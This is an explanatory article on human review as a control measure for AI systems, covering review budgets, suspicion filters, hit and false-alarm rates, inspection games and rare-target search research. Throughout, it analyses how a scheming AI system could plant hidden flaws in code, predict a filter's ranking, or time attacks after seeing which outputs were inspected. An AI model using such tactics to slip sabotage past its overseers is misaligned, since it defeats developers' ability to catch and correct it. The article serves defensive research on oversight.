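# Human review as a limit on controlling AI systems whose work exceeds expert judgement

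## How human review is meant to catch a dangerous AI output

In human review, a qualified person examines an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. This review is one of the safeguards in AI control, a branch of AI safety research on how developers can get useful work from a system that may be working against them. The outputs reviewed are mostly code, mathematical proofs and research, and the reviewers are engineers and scientists with limited time.

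A developer may run an AI system it does not trust because the system is useful and nobody has a dependable way to establish trust beforehand. Tests show only how a system behaved during the tests. By their own figures, some companies already use AI to write most of their new code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the US securities regulator that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic did not define "contribution", which could mean a line or a whole set of changes, and the figure comes from internal records that no outsider has verified, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). At Google, the share of new code that AI generates and human developers then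 review rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 75 percent in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Meta was aiming for a similar level by the middle of 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). There is also recent reason for caution, since several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 involved autonomous AI agents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

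### From output to verdict

Suppose a company's AI system proposes a change to the code that decides who may log in to its servers. The change is forty lines long and passes the automatic tests. A senior engineer must approve it before it takes effect. She could judge it well, but the system proposes 10,000 changes a month, and she and her colleagues can properly read only 200. This limit is their *review budget*, the number of outputs or hours of reading that the available experts can manage in a given period.

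A cheaper automatic check, called the *filter*, therefore has to choose the 200 outputs the experts see, which it does by ranking all the outputs by how suspicious they look. The filter is often another AI model that the company has more reason to trust. *Escalation* means passing an output to a human expert because the filter flagged it as suspicious. The engineer reads the login change, and her verdict determines whether it goes live, goes back for more work, or leads the company to stop and investigate what the system was doing.

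METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, uses human review to check its own test results. One evaluation produces about 1,000 runs, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs in which a model may have earned its score without really doing the task. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide the final scores.

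Reviewers have to judge an output before it causes harm, unless the harm can be undone. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, cite banking fraud as a case where late detection can be good enough, because the bank can sometimes still reverse the transaction. The harm is harder to undo when a login change has already let an intruder in.

An *honest error* is a flaw that nobody meant to introduce. For example, new code might overlook expired accounts, so their owners can still log in. A *hidden flaw* is introduced on purpose and made to look harmless, though it could be the same line of code. A good record of catching honest errors is weak evidence that reviewers will catch hidden flaws, because a system that plants a flaw can favour the kind they tend to overlook.

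Suppose 5 of the month's 10,000 changes are truly bad. The *base rate*, the share of all outputs that are truly bad, is 0.05 percent. (When people are searching for something they want, such as an important theorem in a pile of manuscripts, the base rate is the share of outputs that contain it.) The 200 changes that the filter escalates include 4 of the 5 bad ones, and the engineers recognise 3 of those 4. Their *hit rate*, the share of truly bad outputs that a reviewer recognises as bad after examining them, is 75 percent. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that a reviewer or filter wrongly marks as bad. The engineers reject 10 of the 196 sound changes they read, so their false-alarm rate is about 5 percent. The filter escalates 196 of the 9,995 sound changes, so its rate is about 2 percent.

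The share of errors a reviewer catches means little without the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, quantify this trade-off in a mathematical model of an organisation whose reviewers are out of practice and whose automatic checker has just failed. When the organisation tolerates false alarms on 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, the share of errors its reviewers detect rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent, with no change in their skill.

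### What the arrangement takes for granted

All of this assumes that an expert who looks hard enough will recognise a bad output. Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, find the same assumption in research on AI control. In the protocols they describe, which go back to work by Greenblatt and colleagues in 2024, trusted people can carry out a limited number of audits, and an audit is assumed to reveal a successful attack, which is a hit rate of 100 percent in the terms above.

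Assuming that an expert will recognize a bad output when she sees it is convenient, because research on escalation can then concentrate on which outputs to send her. The method in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), for example, calls on an expert as rarely as possible while keeping the fraction of AI errors that escape audit below a limit the user sets. This guarantee is useful, but it does not cover whether the expert correctly judges the outputs she receives.

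Reviewers' real hit rate is hard to measure because the flaws they miss are not counted. Gan and Gan recommend planting errors in work that people have already verified, then scoring reviewers on how many they catch. In AI-written research, the planted error might be a wrong sign, an unsuitable statistical test, or test data that has leaked into the training data. The score applies only to the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

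### Three ways for review to fail

**The expert cannot judge the work.** In the extreme case, an AI produces *superhuman-quality output*, which the best available experts could not have produced and cannot readily judge by reading. Experts can also struggle to judge work well below that level. Manheim and Homewood argue that nobody can meaningfully oversee, in real time, the changes that language models make to complex software, because even its active developers often do not understand what a change will do.

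They also separate two reasons why a reviewer misses something. She may be fallible, or she may lack the understanding needed to spot that type of failure, and further review helps only with fallibility. Suppose two engineers would each miss the flaw in the login change 40 percent of the time through ordinary slips. If their slips are independent, both miss it only 16 percent of the time. But if neither knows how the system treats expired accounts, more readings won't help.

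Reviewers can also lose their ability to judge. Gan and Gan cite a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. After clinics introduced AI to help detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so a change in effort or in the mix of patients may account for some of the fall. In Gan and Gan's own model, which is illustrative rather than empirical, the organisation with the best automatic checker detects 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works but 21.5 percent when it first fails, because the organisation no longer pays for its people to practise.

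**There is too much output to review.** An expert could judge any single output, given enough time. Business Standard also reports from Anthropic's filing that the average daily volume of code per engineer between July and September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If people read all of that code in the same number of hours as before, each line would get about a forty-fifth of the attention it once had. With five times the reading hours, it would get about a ninth.

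*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) centres its discussion of human review on the fact that a larger fleet of AI agents can produce more code without adding anyone who can review it. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) finds a bottleneck at code review in firms that adopt AI agents. Anthropic's agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, though some of that time is spent waiting for instructions and decisions rather than review. A filter that sends only some outputs to reviewers reduces their workload, but nobody reads the outputs it lets through.

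**Bad outputs are so rare that reviewers' attention lapses.** An engineer who has approved five hundred sound changes in a row expects the next one to be sound, and she is nearly always right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* observes that when the harm from a missed defect feels remote, a shallow reading becomes the rational choice even for someone who means to be careful. Manheim and Homewood list boredom and alert fatigue among the ways human control breaks down. In the example, the filter raised the share of bad changes from 5 in 10,000 to 4 in 200, but the engineers still read 49 sound changes for every bad one.

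A filter can also impair the judgement of the person who relies on it. People working with an imperfect automatic aid tend to miss problems it fails to flag and to follow it when it is wrong. Gan and Gan take this from a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that the effect also occurs in experts and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

These failures have different remedies. Adding reviewers reduces how much each one has to read. Planting flaws in the material may keep reviewers alert, though checking those flaws uses up some of the review budget. Neither measure helps a reviewer understand work that is beyond her expertise.

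### The ceiling claim

According to the ceiling claim, that lack of understanding sets a limit on human review that better organisation cannot raise. In its strongest form, the claim is that review protects a developer only up to the level of its best reviewers. Beyond that level, an expert cannot tell superhuman-quality output with a hidden flaw from sound work. Her hit rate (the share of flawed outputs she rejects) is then no higher than her false-alarm rate (the share of sound outputs she rejects), so she does no better than rejecting outputs at random.

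When experts cannot recognise a bad output, their verdicts are no better than chance, and a larger review budget only buys more of them. A better filter does not help, because it can only put more of the bad outputs in front of someone who will not recognise them. If the developer judges filters by comparing their rankings with expert verdicts, it also becomes hard to tell whether one filter is better than another. Planted flaws help only with the kinds of flaws that people can think of.

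Worse, the developer may not notice when it passes the limit. Reviewers may find fewer bad outputs each month because the system is producing fewer or because they are becoming less able to spot them, and they can't tell which from the count alone.

There are four replies to this:

- Checking is easier than making, so an expert may recognise a flaw in work that she could never have produced herself.
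- AI assistants can help the reviewer, for instance by pointing her to the step that most needs her attention.
- Machine-checked proofs and tests can replace reading wherever people can state exactly what the output has to do.
- Developers need control only while systems are near human level, and past that point they would have to rest their trust on something other than review.

### How near the systems are

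How soon these problems matter in practice depends on how close AI systems are to the limits of expert judgement. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs for it, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 17.4 hours, or 3.1 hours if the model must succeed 80 percent of the time, though METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. A single output may therefore represent more than a day of skilled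 work, which a reviewer cannot check by redoing it.

But benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons badly overstate what AI can do in actual research, and internal figures from OpenAI give him some support. *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the unaided success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. That is quick progress, but without help the agents still did not succeed on about two in three of the longer tasks.

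*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The new tasks include some that are much longer and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The experts could therefore still recognise poor output on this kind of open-ended work, but spotting a hidden flaw in a good design would have been a harder test of them.

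## How much a fixed number of reviews can catch

An expert stops a bad output only if it reaches her and she recognises it as bad. If *r* is the chance that it reaches her, and *s* is the chance that she recognises it when it does (her hit rate), the chance of catching it is *r* × *s*.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a week, exactly one of them bad, and experts can review 100 of them. If they choose the 100 at random, *r*, the chance that the bad output is among them, is 0.01. With a hit rate of 0.9, they have a 0.9 percent chance of catching it each week, or about one catch every two years. A filter that has a 70 percent chance of including the bad output in the 100 raises *r* to 0.7 and the weekly chance of a catch to 63 percent, with the same number of reviews.

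If the work becomes harder to judge, so that *s* falls to 0.3 while the filter stays equally good, the chance of a catch drops to 21 percent. Even if the developer hired enough people to read all 10,000 outputs, making *r* equal to 1, they would catch the bad one only 30 percent of the time. Because *r* cannot exceed 1, *r* × *s* cannot exceed *s*, which is the exact form of the ceiling claim. The first 100 reviews, with the filter's help, already yield 21 of the 30 available percentage points, and the other 9,900 would add only nine. Doubling the experts' hit rate to 0.6 would add 21 points without any extra reviews.

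The multiplication holds only if *s* describes the bad outputs that the filter escalates. The filter and the expert may respond to the same clues. The flaws that reach her would then be the ones she finds easy to spot, and the hard ones would be among the 9,900 outputs that nobody reads. Her hit rate on escalated outputs would therefore overstate what she could achieve by reading everything, and the real ceiling would be lower than it looks.

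### One attempt or many

A 21 percent chance of detection is poor protection against a single attempt, but the chance of catching at least one rises with repeated attempts. If a system makes ten attempts and experts have an independent 21 percent chance of catching each, they miss all ten about 9 percent of the time (0.79^10) and catch at least one about 91 percent of the time.

The developer may need only one catch. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector with few inspections and many periods to cover, and ends the game at the first detected violation because an identified violator may then face much tighter surveillance. But the attempts before that catch have already succeeded, and at a 21 percent catch rate there are nearly four of them on average. The limit therefore matters most for a rare attack that needs to work only once.

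The 91 percent figure also depends on the attempts being independent. A hit rate of 0.3 could mean that experts have a 30 percent chance of spotting any flaw, or that they reliably spot three kinds of flaw in ten and never spot the other seven. In the second case, a system that repeats one kind of flaw ten times has only about a 30 percent chance of being caught, because experts who miss the flaw the first time will miss it every time.

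How to choose what to review also depends on whether the attacker gets one chance or many. *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (Meng, 2012) gives an example with 880 passengers, one of them a terrorist, and enough staff to search 220. The screeners know exactly how likely each passenger is to be the terrorist. If they search the 220 most likely passengers, the terrorist escapes 15 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if they choose at random.

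Meng was answering an article by Press, who had proposed a weaker bias toward selecting high-risk passengers. Press's rule minimises the average number of times the terrorist passes a checkpoint before someone selects him. Under this rule, the terrorist in Meng's example escapes a single check 34 percent of the time. Meng objected that a terrorist who carries out his plot on a plane does not come back to be searched again, so the average number of passes is the wrong thing to minimise. As the number of passes grows, the best policy approaches searching everyone at the same rate.

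For a single attack, it makes sense to use the review budget on the outputs the filter ranks highest. This depends on the rankings being right, as Meng assumes, and on the passengers not changing their behaviour in response to them.

### What a clean sample can establish

Manufacturers have long had to judge a large batch, or lot, from a small sample, using statistical methods called acceptance sampling. *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines a plan for a lot of a given size as the number of items to sample and the largest number of defective items in the sample at which the buyer still accepts the lot. An operating characteristic curve gives the probability of accepting the lot for each possible share of defective items in it. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* plots one for a plan in which the inspector samples 52 items and accepts the lot if no more than three are defective.

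Plans like this suit a buyer who can tolerate a few faulty parts. A weekly sample of 52 from the 10,000 outputs would include the bad one about once in 200 weeks. Even then, the lot would pass, because one defect is within the plan's allowance.

A developer worried about a single dangerous output would set the allowance at zero. Even then, if a random sample contains no defective items, an inspector can state only an upper bound on the number in the whole lot (ASTM, 2009). Suppose reviewers read 100 of the 10,000 outputs at random and find no bad ones. If they never miss a bad output they read, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 300 of the 10,000 are bad. If they catch only 30 percent of the bad outputs they read, the bound rises to almost 1,000.

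Reviewers who miss problems weaken the evidence from a clean result as much as a smaller sample would. Inspectors of imported plants allow for this. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) lists the efficacy of detection as a parameter separate from sample size.

Nuclear inspectors have a somewhat easier task. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr of the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how the agency judges a sample of the items that a plant operator has declared. The agency uses the probability of finding at least one defective item when enough are defective for someone to acquire a significant quantity of nuclear material. When it takes many defective items to reach that quantity, the inspectors need to find only one.

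The table applies the same measure to the 10,000 weekly outputs. It gives the number of random reviews needed for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one flaw, assuming that experts miss each flaw independently.

| Bad outputs among 10,000 | Hit rate 1.0 | Hit rate 0.9 | Hit rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | impossible | impossible |
| 10 | about 2,600 | about 2,900 | about 8,600 |
| 100 | about 290 | about 330 | about 980 |

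Even weak reviewers who read a tenth of the material will probably find part of an attack that needs a hundred bad outputs to succeed. If the attack needs only one, random sampling is close to useless, and imperfect reviewers would not have a 95 percent chance of catching it even if they read everything.

### Reviews per true find

So far the sums have ignored false alarms, which take up much of the experts' time. Suppose a checker examines every output. A share *p* of them is bad (the base rate), and the checker marks a fraction *s* of those, so true alarms make up *p* × *s* of all outputs. The remaining 1 − *p* are sound, and the checker wrongly marks a fraction *f* of them, its false-alarm rate. Dividing all alarms by the true ones gives:

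alarms per true find = 1 + (1 − *p*) × *f* / (*p* × *s*)

If the checker is a filter and each alarm goes to an expert, this expression gives the number of reviews per true find. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, derive the same expression for a search in which the rare item is wanted, such as a valid solution among many invalid ones written by AI. There it is the number of candidates that experts must read for each valid solution they receive.

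If one output in 10,000 is bad and a checker has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the formula gives about 556 false alarms for each bad output caught. The ratio is this high, even though most people would call such a checker accurate, because 5 percent of 9,999 sound outputs is about 500, while 90 percent of one bad output is less than one.

In the strongest form of the ceiling claim, the hit rate falls to the false-alarm rate. The formula then reduces to 1/*p*, or 10,000 alarms per true find.

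*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that watches a computer network for intruders. It assumes a small installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, software that flags all 20 can flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. A modest loss of sensitivity lowers the share of real alarms much less than a rise in false alarms does. If the software flags only 70 percent of the intrusive records, the share falls to 58 percent, but if it flags all of them along with one harmless record in 1,000, the share falls to about 2 percent.

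Axelsson expected that an operator who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all, even if she had time to investigate each one. He did not measure this, but it fits the results of *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake IDs in which people made more errors on whichever kind of case was rarer. Ignoring the alarms defeats their purpose, but *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every one is costly too. It proposes rules for when to respond, which it calls waiting-time policies. Waiting is reasonable if the harm builds up slowly, but not if a single output can do all the damage.

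Filtering outputs before expert review makes the burden much lighter. In the weekly example, the filter escalates 100 outputs, which include the bad one 70 percent of the time, so the base rate in the experts' pile is 0.7 percent instead of 0.01 percent. If the experts wrongly reject 5 percent of the sound outputs they read, about one in 9 of their rejections is correct at a hit rate of 0.9, and about one in 25 at a hit rate of 0.3. Either ratio is manageable for a team that rejects five or six outputs a week, but at the lower hit rate the team would catch a bad output only about every five weeks and would have to take every rejection seriously in the meantime.

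Reading also takes time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) counts over 70,000 messages and files that AI agents exchanged between 8 and 13 July during an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At one minute each, reading them all would take one person about 1,170 hours, or 29 weeks of full-time work. A minute may be enough for a short message but is far too little for a long file, let alone a mathematical proof. At ten minutes each, the total would be nearly 12,000 hours.

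### Adding reviewers

Having several experts review the same output, and rejecting it if any of them objects, catches more bad outputs than a single review but also rejects more sound ones. If five experts each catch 30 percent of bad outputs and err independently, all five miss a flaw about 17 percent of the time (0.7^5), so together they catch 83 percent. If each wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound outputs, at least one of the five will object to a sound output 23 percent of the time.

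The developer could require a majority of the five reviewers to object before treating an output as flawed. That nearly eliminates false alarms, since at least three of the five would wrongly object to the same sound output only about once in 900 cases. But it also cuts the catch rate to 16 percent, compared with 30 percent for one expert working alone. A majority vote amplifies whatever reviewers usually do, and reviewers with a hit rate of 0.3 usually miss the flaw.

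With 100 reviews a week, the experts can read 100 outputs once or 20 outputs five times. Reading 20 outputs five times is better only if the filter puts the bad output in its top 20 more than about a quarter of the time, which an accurate filter might well do. If the experts choose outputs at random, they do better to read 100 outputs once, because four more opinions on an output that is almost certainly sound add very little.

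All of these gains depend on the experts' errors being independent. If all five miss the same things, together they catch 30 percent, the same as one expert alone.

Real groups probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that half of all flaws are beyond every expert on a team, and that each expert independently catches 60 percent of the rest. Each expert then has a hit rate of 0.3, as before, but five together catch just under 50 percent of all flaws, and a hundred would catch no more than 50 percent. A developer who measured only individual hit rates could not distinguish this team from one that would catch 83 percent. To distinguish them, the developer would have to give the same flawed outputs to several experts and check whether they miss the same flaws.

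Nie and colleagues measured something close to this with AI judges. They had a single model judge the same mathematical solutions many times and used the share of votes against each solution to decide which to reject. Extra votes at first helped to reject more of the invalid solutions while keeping nearly all the valid ones, and then stopped helping. More votes gave a better estimate of how likely the model was to reject a solution, but they could not change which errors it tended to miss. People differ from one another more than repeated runs of one model do, so adding experts to a panel should keep helping for longer. How much longer depends on how differently they think, which is a reason to choose reviewers with different training even if some are individually weaker.

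### Choosing what to review when an opponent can adapt

Everything above assumes that the bad output stays the same however people inspect it, but a system that hides flaws on purpose might adapt to the inspection. Economists and mathematicians study such contests as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is following the rules. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, in *Inspection games*, trace the subject to the analysis of arms control and disarmament in the 1960s, and survey later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

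*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If inspectors never came, nobody would have a reason to pay. If they checked everyone, nobody would dodge the fare, and the inspectors would cost more than they brought in. The stable outcome is to check at random, with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, inspectors would check one passenger in 20, so dodging the fare would cost as much on average as buying a ticket.

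In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors were bringing in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus reports that the actual fares and fines roughly fitted the model, so fines should have covered the cost. One explanation he offers is that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start work, so the checks were not truly random.

The smallest version of von Stengel's game shows most easily why it helps to be unpredictable. Suppose a week's work comes in two batches, and the experts have time to inspect one. The system can plant a flaw in at most one batch, and inspecting that batch always reveals the flaw. Before producing the second batch, the system learns whether the experts inspected the first. It loses as much if the flaw is found as it gains if the flaw is missed.

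- If the experts always inspect the first batch, the system plants its flaw in the second and succeeds every time. Always inspecting the second batch fails in the same way.
- If they toss a coin, the system can wait. Half the time it sees the experts spend their only inspection on the first batch, and it then plants a flaw in the second at no risk.
- The best they can do is to inspect the first batch with probability one third, and otherwise the second. Whether the system acts at once or waits, its expected gain is then a third of a full success.

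Hiding the inspections would help the experts more than adjusting the odds would. If the system could not see whether they had inspected the first batch, choosing which batch to inspect by coin toss would give it an even chance of being caught in either one, and its expected gain would fall to zero. In practice, this means hiding from the system which outputs people have read and how many reviews are left.

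Von Stengel also proves that the inspector's best schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections remain, not on how many violations the other side intends or has already got away with. This helps a developer, who cannot know what earlier reviews missed.

By contrast, a system may be able to predict a filter's ranking. If so, it may be able to keep a bad output out of the top 100, and *r* could fall from 0.7 to nearly zero. The experts could guard against this by setting aside 20 of their 100 reviews for outputs chosen at random. Every output would then have some chance of review, but only about 0.2 percent, which is too low to offer much protection against a single attack.

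Random selection becomes much more useful if the experts can narrow the field first. Avenhaus reports that in arms control the best inspection plans put more effort where a cheater would gain most, and that cheating then concentrates in those places too. Suppose that only 400 of the 10,000 outputs touch code, such as the login system, where one flaw could do serious harm. If the experts draw their 100 reviews at random from those 400, *r* rises to 25 percent, and guessing about the filter cannot lower it. With a hit rate of 0.9, they would catch a bad output among the 400 about 22 percent of the time. The weak point is that the list of 400 has to include every place where a flaw would be dangerous.

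Inspection can also deter cheating. In Avenhaus's basic model of a treaty, a state complies if the chance of detection exceeds its gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty. At a 63 percent chance of detection, a penalty of about 0.6 times the gain is enough. At 21 percent, the penalty has to be almost four times the gain, and at 0.9 percent, about 110 times. Even if experts with a hit rate of 0.3 read everything, the penalty would have to be more than twice the gain.

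False alarms complicate deterrence, because a state that may be accused anyway has less to lose by cheating. Avenhaus shows that when false alarms are possible, an inspector who decides case by case whether to inspect cannot keep the other side fully honest. He can if he inspects every time and credibly announces in advance the false-alarm rate he will accept. His best choice is the lowest rate at which he still detects enough cheating to deter it. The inspector in von Stengel's game also benefits from revealing his policy. If he can commit to inspecting at random times, the other side acts legally for as long as he has inspections left.

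These results apply only partly to AI systems. The deterrence threshold assumes an opponent that weighs gains against penalties, and it is unclear what would count as a penalty for an AI system, or whether the prospect of one would change its behaviour. Secrecy and random selection make it harder for a system to steer a bad output past the reviewers, whether or not penalties deter it, but they affect only *r*. Von Stengel's model assumes that an inspector who looks in the right place always sees the violation, but an expert with a hit rate of 0.3 will usually miss it.

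## People searching for rare targets in baggage and medical scans

The calculations above treat an expert's hit rate as fixed, but people searching a picture miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect* ("prevalence" means the base rate). If a developer tests reviewers on a set in which half the outputs are bad, the measured hit rate may be far higher than the reviewers' hit rate in a week when one output in 10,000 is bad.

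Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked twelve people to look for tools in rough imitations of baggage X-rays, made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects on a noisy background. The observers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. The one-in-a-hundred condition used 2,000 pictures so that 20 would contain a tool.

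Wolfe and colleagues also mixed common and rare targets in one test. Observers missed 11 percent of the most common targets, 25 percent of the less common ones and 52 percent of the rarest, so finding common targets did not keep them alert to rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a similar pattern in a phone game about screening luggage. Players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. They also had less practice with the rare items, which may explain part of the gap. A code reviewer who rejects several careless errors a day could similarly miss the kind of hidden flaw that matters most if she has never seen one.

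### Trained screeners and radiologists

Training does not seem to remove the effect. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* (Hopkin) describes an experiment in which 125 newly trained US airport screeners searched five sets of simulated bags. Threats appeared in half the bags in the fourth set and in at most 5 percent of the bags in each of the other four. The screeners were better at finding threats in the fourth set.

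Targets are rarer still in breast cancer screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's workload over nine months, and the radiologists took them for real patients. Six radiologists later read the same cases as an experiment, with cancer in half of them, and missed fewer cancers. Miss rates in the ordinary workload were as high as 30 percent, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

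The two readings differed in more than the base rate. But Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because doctors would presumably try harder when they believe a case belongs to a patient than when they know it is part of an experiment.

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found that neither radiologists nor novices were more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones. One explanation it offers is that the task was fairly easy and people made few errors of any kind. If so, rarity should increase misses most when the work is hard to judge.

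In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large low-prevalence effect overall, with no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The average size of the effect is less certain because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when striking results are easier to publish. Few of the studies tested base rates below 1 percent, which reviewers looking for sabotage would probably face.

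### Why searchers give up too soon

Suppose a screener has just passed 300 harmless bags. She now wants more evidence before she calls an object a threat, and she moves on sooner from a bag if nothing has caught her eye. As a result, she raises fewer false alarms but misses more threats. Because almost every bag is harmless, she is still right nearly every time and has little reason to notice the change.

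People look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. In mammography, an estimated 24 to 36 percent of missed targets are in areas the radiologist never searched, according to *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*. Searchers can also look straight at a rare target and fail to identify it, according to CREST's *Detecting rare targets*.

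Signal detection theory, the usual mathematics for such tasks, separates a searcher's *sensitivity* (how well she can tell targets from everything else) from her *criterion* (how much evidence she needs before she reports a target). Suppose a reviewer's impression of how suspicious each output is can be measured as a number. The numbers for sound outputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those for bad outputs follow the same curve shifted up by *d*, her sensitivity. If *d* is 2 and she sets her criterion at 1, rejecting everything above it, she catches 84 percent of the bad outputs and wrongly rejects 16 percent of the sound ones. If she raises her criterion to 2, she catches 50 percent and wrongly rejects about 2 percent, although her sensitivity has not changed.

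Raising the threshold is even the sensible thing to do if all mistakes count the same. When a miss is *k* times as costly as a false alarm and a share *p* of the outputs is bad, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is:

threshold = *d*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*) / (*k* × *p*)] / *d*

With *p* at 1 percent and *k* at 1, the threshold is about 3.3, and the reviewer catches only about 10 percent of the bad outputs. To lower the threshold back to 1, she would have to treat a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Real searchers don't raise their thresholds nearly this much. If they did, Wolfe's observers would have missed far more than 30 percent of the targets.

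Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifts the criterion a lot but has no consistent effect on sensitivity (*d*). The ceiling claim describes a different problem, in which the expert cannot tell good from bad at all and *d* is zero. When a reviewer misses targets because her criterion is strict, a developer can recover those hits by getting her to relax it, if the developer is willing to accept more false alarms.

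The low-prevalence effect is also different from the *vigilance decrement*, the fall in detection over a long watch for faint signals, such as blips on a radar screen. Those signals are brief and unpredictable, so an observer can miss one through a moment's inattention, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. In an experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert, whose abstract appears in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, the base rate rose and fell over 1,000 trials of a simulated baggage search. The observers' criterion became stricter as targets grew rarer and looser as they grew more common, whereas tiredness alone should have made the observers steadily worse. Rest breaks may therefore help a tired reviewer, but they don't remove the reviewer's expectation that the next output will be sound.

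### What has raised hit rates

In 2007 Wolfe and another group of colleagues tried several remedies, including having two people search together and making searchers answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of practice in which targets were frequent and searchers learned after each answer whether they were right raised the share of rare targets found. The bursts also raised false alarms, as one would expect from a looser criterion. The airport screeners did better in their last set of bags, straight after the burst, than in the first three, but this doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

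Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, instead scattered planted targets through the task and told searchers after each one whether they had found it. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10 percent of the real displays contained a T. Planted targets worked about as well as a burst. In a later experiment with two possible targets, planted targets raised the hit rate from 68.0 to 75.6 percent. False alarms did not change measurably in either experiment.

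Eye tracking suggested that planting worked by changing where searchers looked first. They started with items resembling the target that Becker and colleagues planted most often, but they did not inspect more items before giving up. This limits the benefit of planting, since searchers got no better at finding one of the two targets when all the planted items showed the other. Planted flaws might therefore not help reviewers find kinds of flaws that nobody had planted.

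Planted displays also take up review time. Suppose a searcher has time for 200 displays, 40 of which contain a target. At a hit rate of 68.0 percent, she finds about 27 targets. If 50 of the 200 displays she reviews are planted, the proportion Becker and colleagues used, she has time for only 150 real ones, which contain 30 targets. Even at a higher hit rate of 75.6 percent, she finds about 23 of them. Planting at this rate helps her find more real targets only if a filter can identify a quarter of the real displays to skip that together contain less than a tenth of the targets.

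Airports avoid most of this extra work. Threat Image Projection adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, so the screener still examines a real bag. A developer could likewise insert a known flaw into a copy of a genuine code change. But the reviewer might stop reading once she found the flaw, and someone would have to make sure the altered copy was never deployed.

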